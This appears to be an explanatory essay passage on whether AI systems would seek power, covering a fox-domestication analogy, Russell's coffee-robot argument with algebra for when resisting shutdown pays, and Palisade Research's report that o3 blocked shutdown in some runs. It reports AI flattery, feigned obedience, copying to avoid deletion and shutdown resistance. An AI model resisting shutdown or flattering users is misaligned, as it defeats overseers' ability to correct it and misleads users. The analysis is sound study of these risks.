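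Breeding can change temperament quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation as parents. By the tenth generation, 18 percent of the pups eagerly sought human contact. Boudry and Friederich think that AI development is more like this than like evolution in the wild, even in a ruthless market, because customers want systems that do as they are told. But they agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers, those best at seizing computers and avoiding deletion would leave the most copies, whatever their designers had wanted.

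But breeders don't always get what they want, because they can select only for what they notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company had trained it partly on users' approving ratings, and people tend to approve of flattery. Similarly, developers who reward systems for appearing obedient may get systems that appear obedient without being obedient. Domestication makes an evolved desire for power less likely, but it doesn't guarantee loyalty.

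### Why many goals make power useful

An AI could seek power without any evolved drive, because power helps with almost any goal. In a 2019 online debate, Russell answered Zador and LeCun with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off first, and the robot can stop that person without penalty, then its best plan for getting the coffee includes stopping them. The robot doesn't need to fear death, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards.

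Simple algebra shows how far Russell's argument applies. Let *V* be the value of finishing the task, and *p* the chance that people will switch the AI off before it finishes. Resisting itself reduces this value by *c*, and has a chance *q* of failing and getting the AI switched off. If resistance succeeds, the AI finishes the task.

value of not resisting = (1 − *p*)*V*

value of resisting = (1 − *q*)*V* − *c*

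Resisting is the better choice only when *q*, the chance that it fails, is less than *p* − *c*/*V*, where *p* is the chance of being switched off. In Russell's example *q* and *c* are both zero, so resisting is better if there is any chance of being switched off. If instead the AI faces a 1 percent chance of being switched off and resisting has a 5 percent chance of failing, it does better not to resist.

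This kind of limit is why Grace doubts that most goals make it worthwhile to take over the universe. Grace would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help with that, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. An AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might likewise do best by selling more things legally. Goals that end soon give even less reason to gather power, since someone trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't stop to earn money for lessons. These limits are less reassuring about a superintelligent AI than about a moderately capable one, because greater ability makes resisting easier and less likely to fail.

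Experiments have produced a mild version of the coffee robot. In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 blocked the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. Google DeepMind researchers then found that, in a similar set-up, the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The models were probably confused about which instruction mattered more, rather than attached to their own existence. This supports Zador and LeCun's view about drives, but also Russell's point that a system can resist people merely because it is trying to finish a job.

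### What an obedient AI could do

Even a perfectly obedient AI could have enormous effects, because people would supply the goals. The Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, has no goals of its own, yet roughly half of humanity depends on it for food. An AI that only followed instructions could similarly design medicines for a health service or weapons for an army. The size of the effect would depend on its ability and on what its users gave it to work with.

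The argument about drives is therefore mostly about who would direct an AI's effects. It matters much less to how large those effects could be, though it matters somewhat, because people would not order everything an AI could do. But obedience can also remove a limit on the people who give the orders. In 1989 several hundred thousand people demonstrated in Leipzig and other East German cities, and the government fell partly because it couldn't count on its soldiers and police to shoot. A government with an obedient automated army would not have depended on their willingness to do so.
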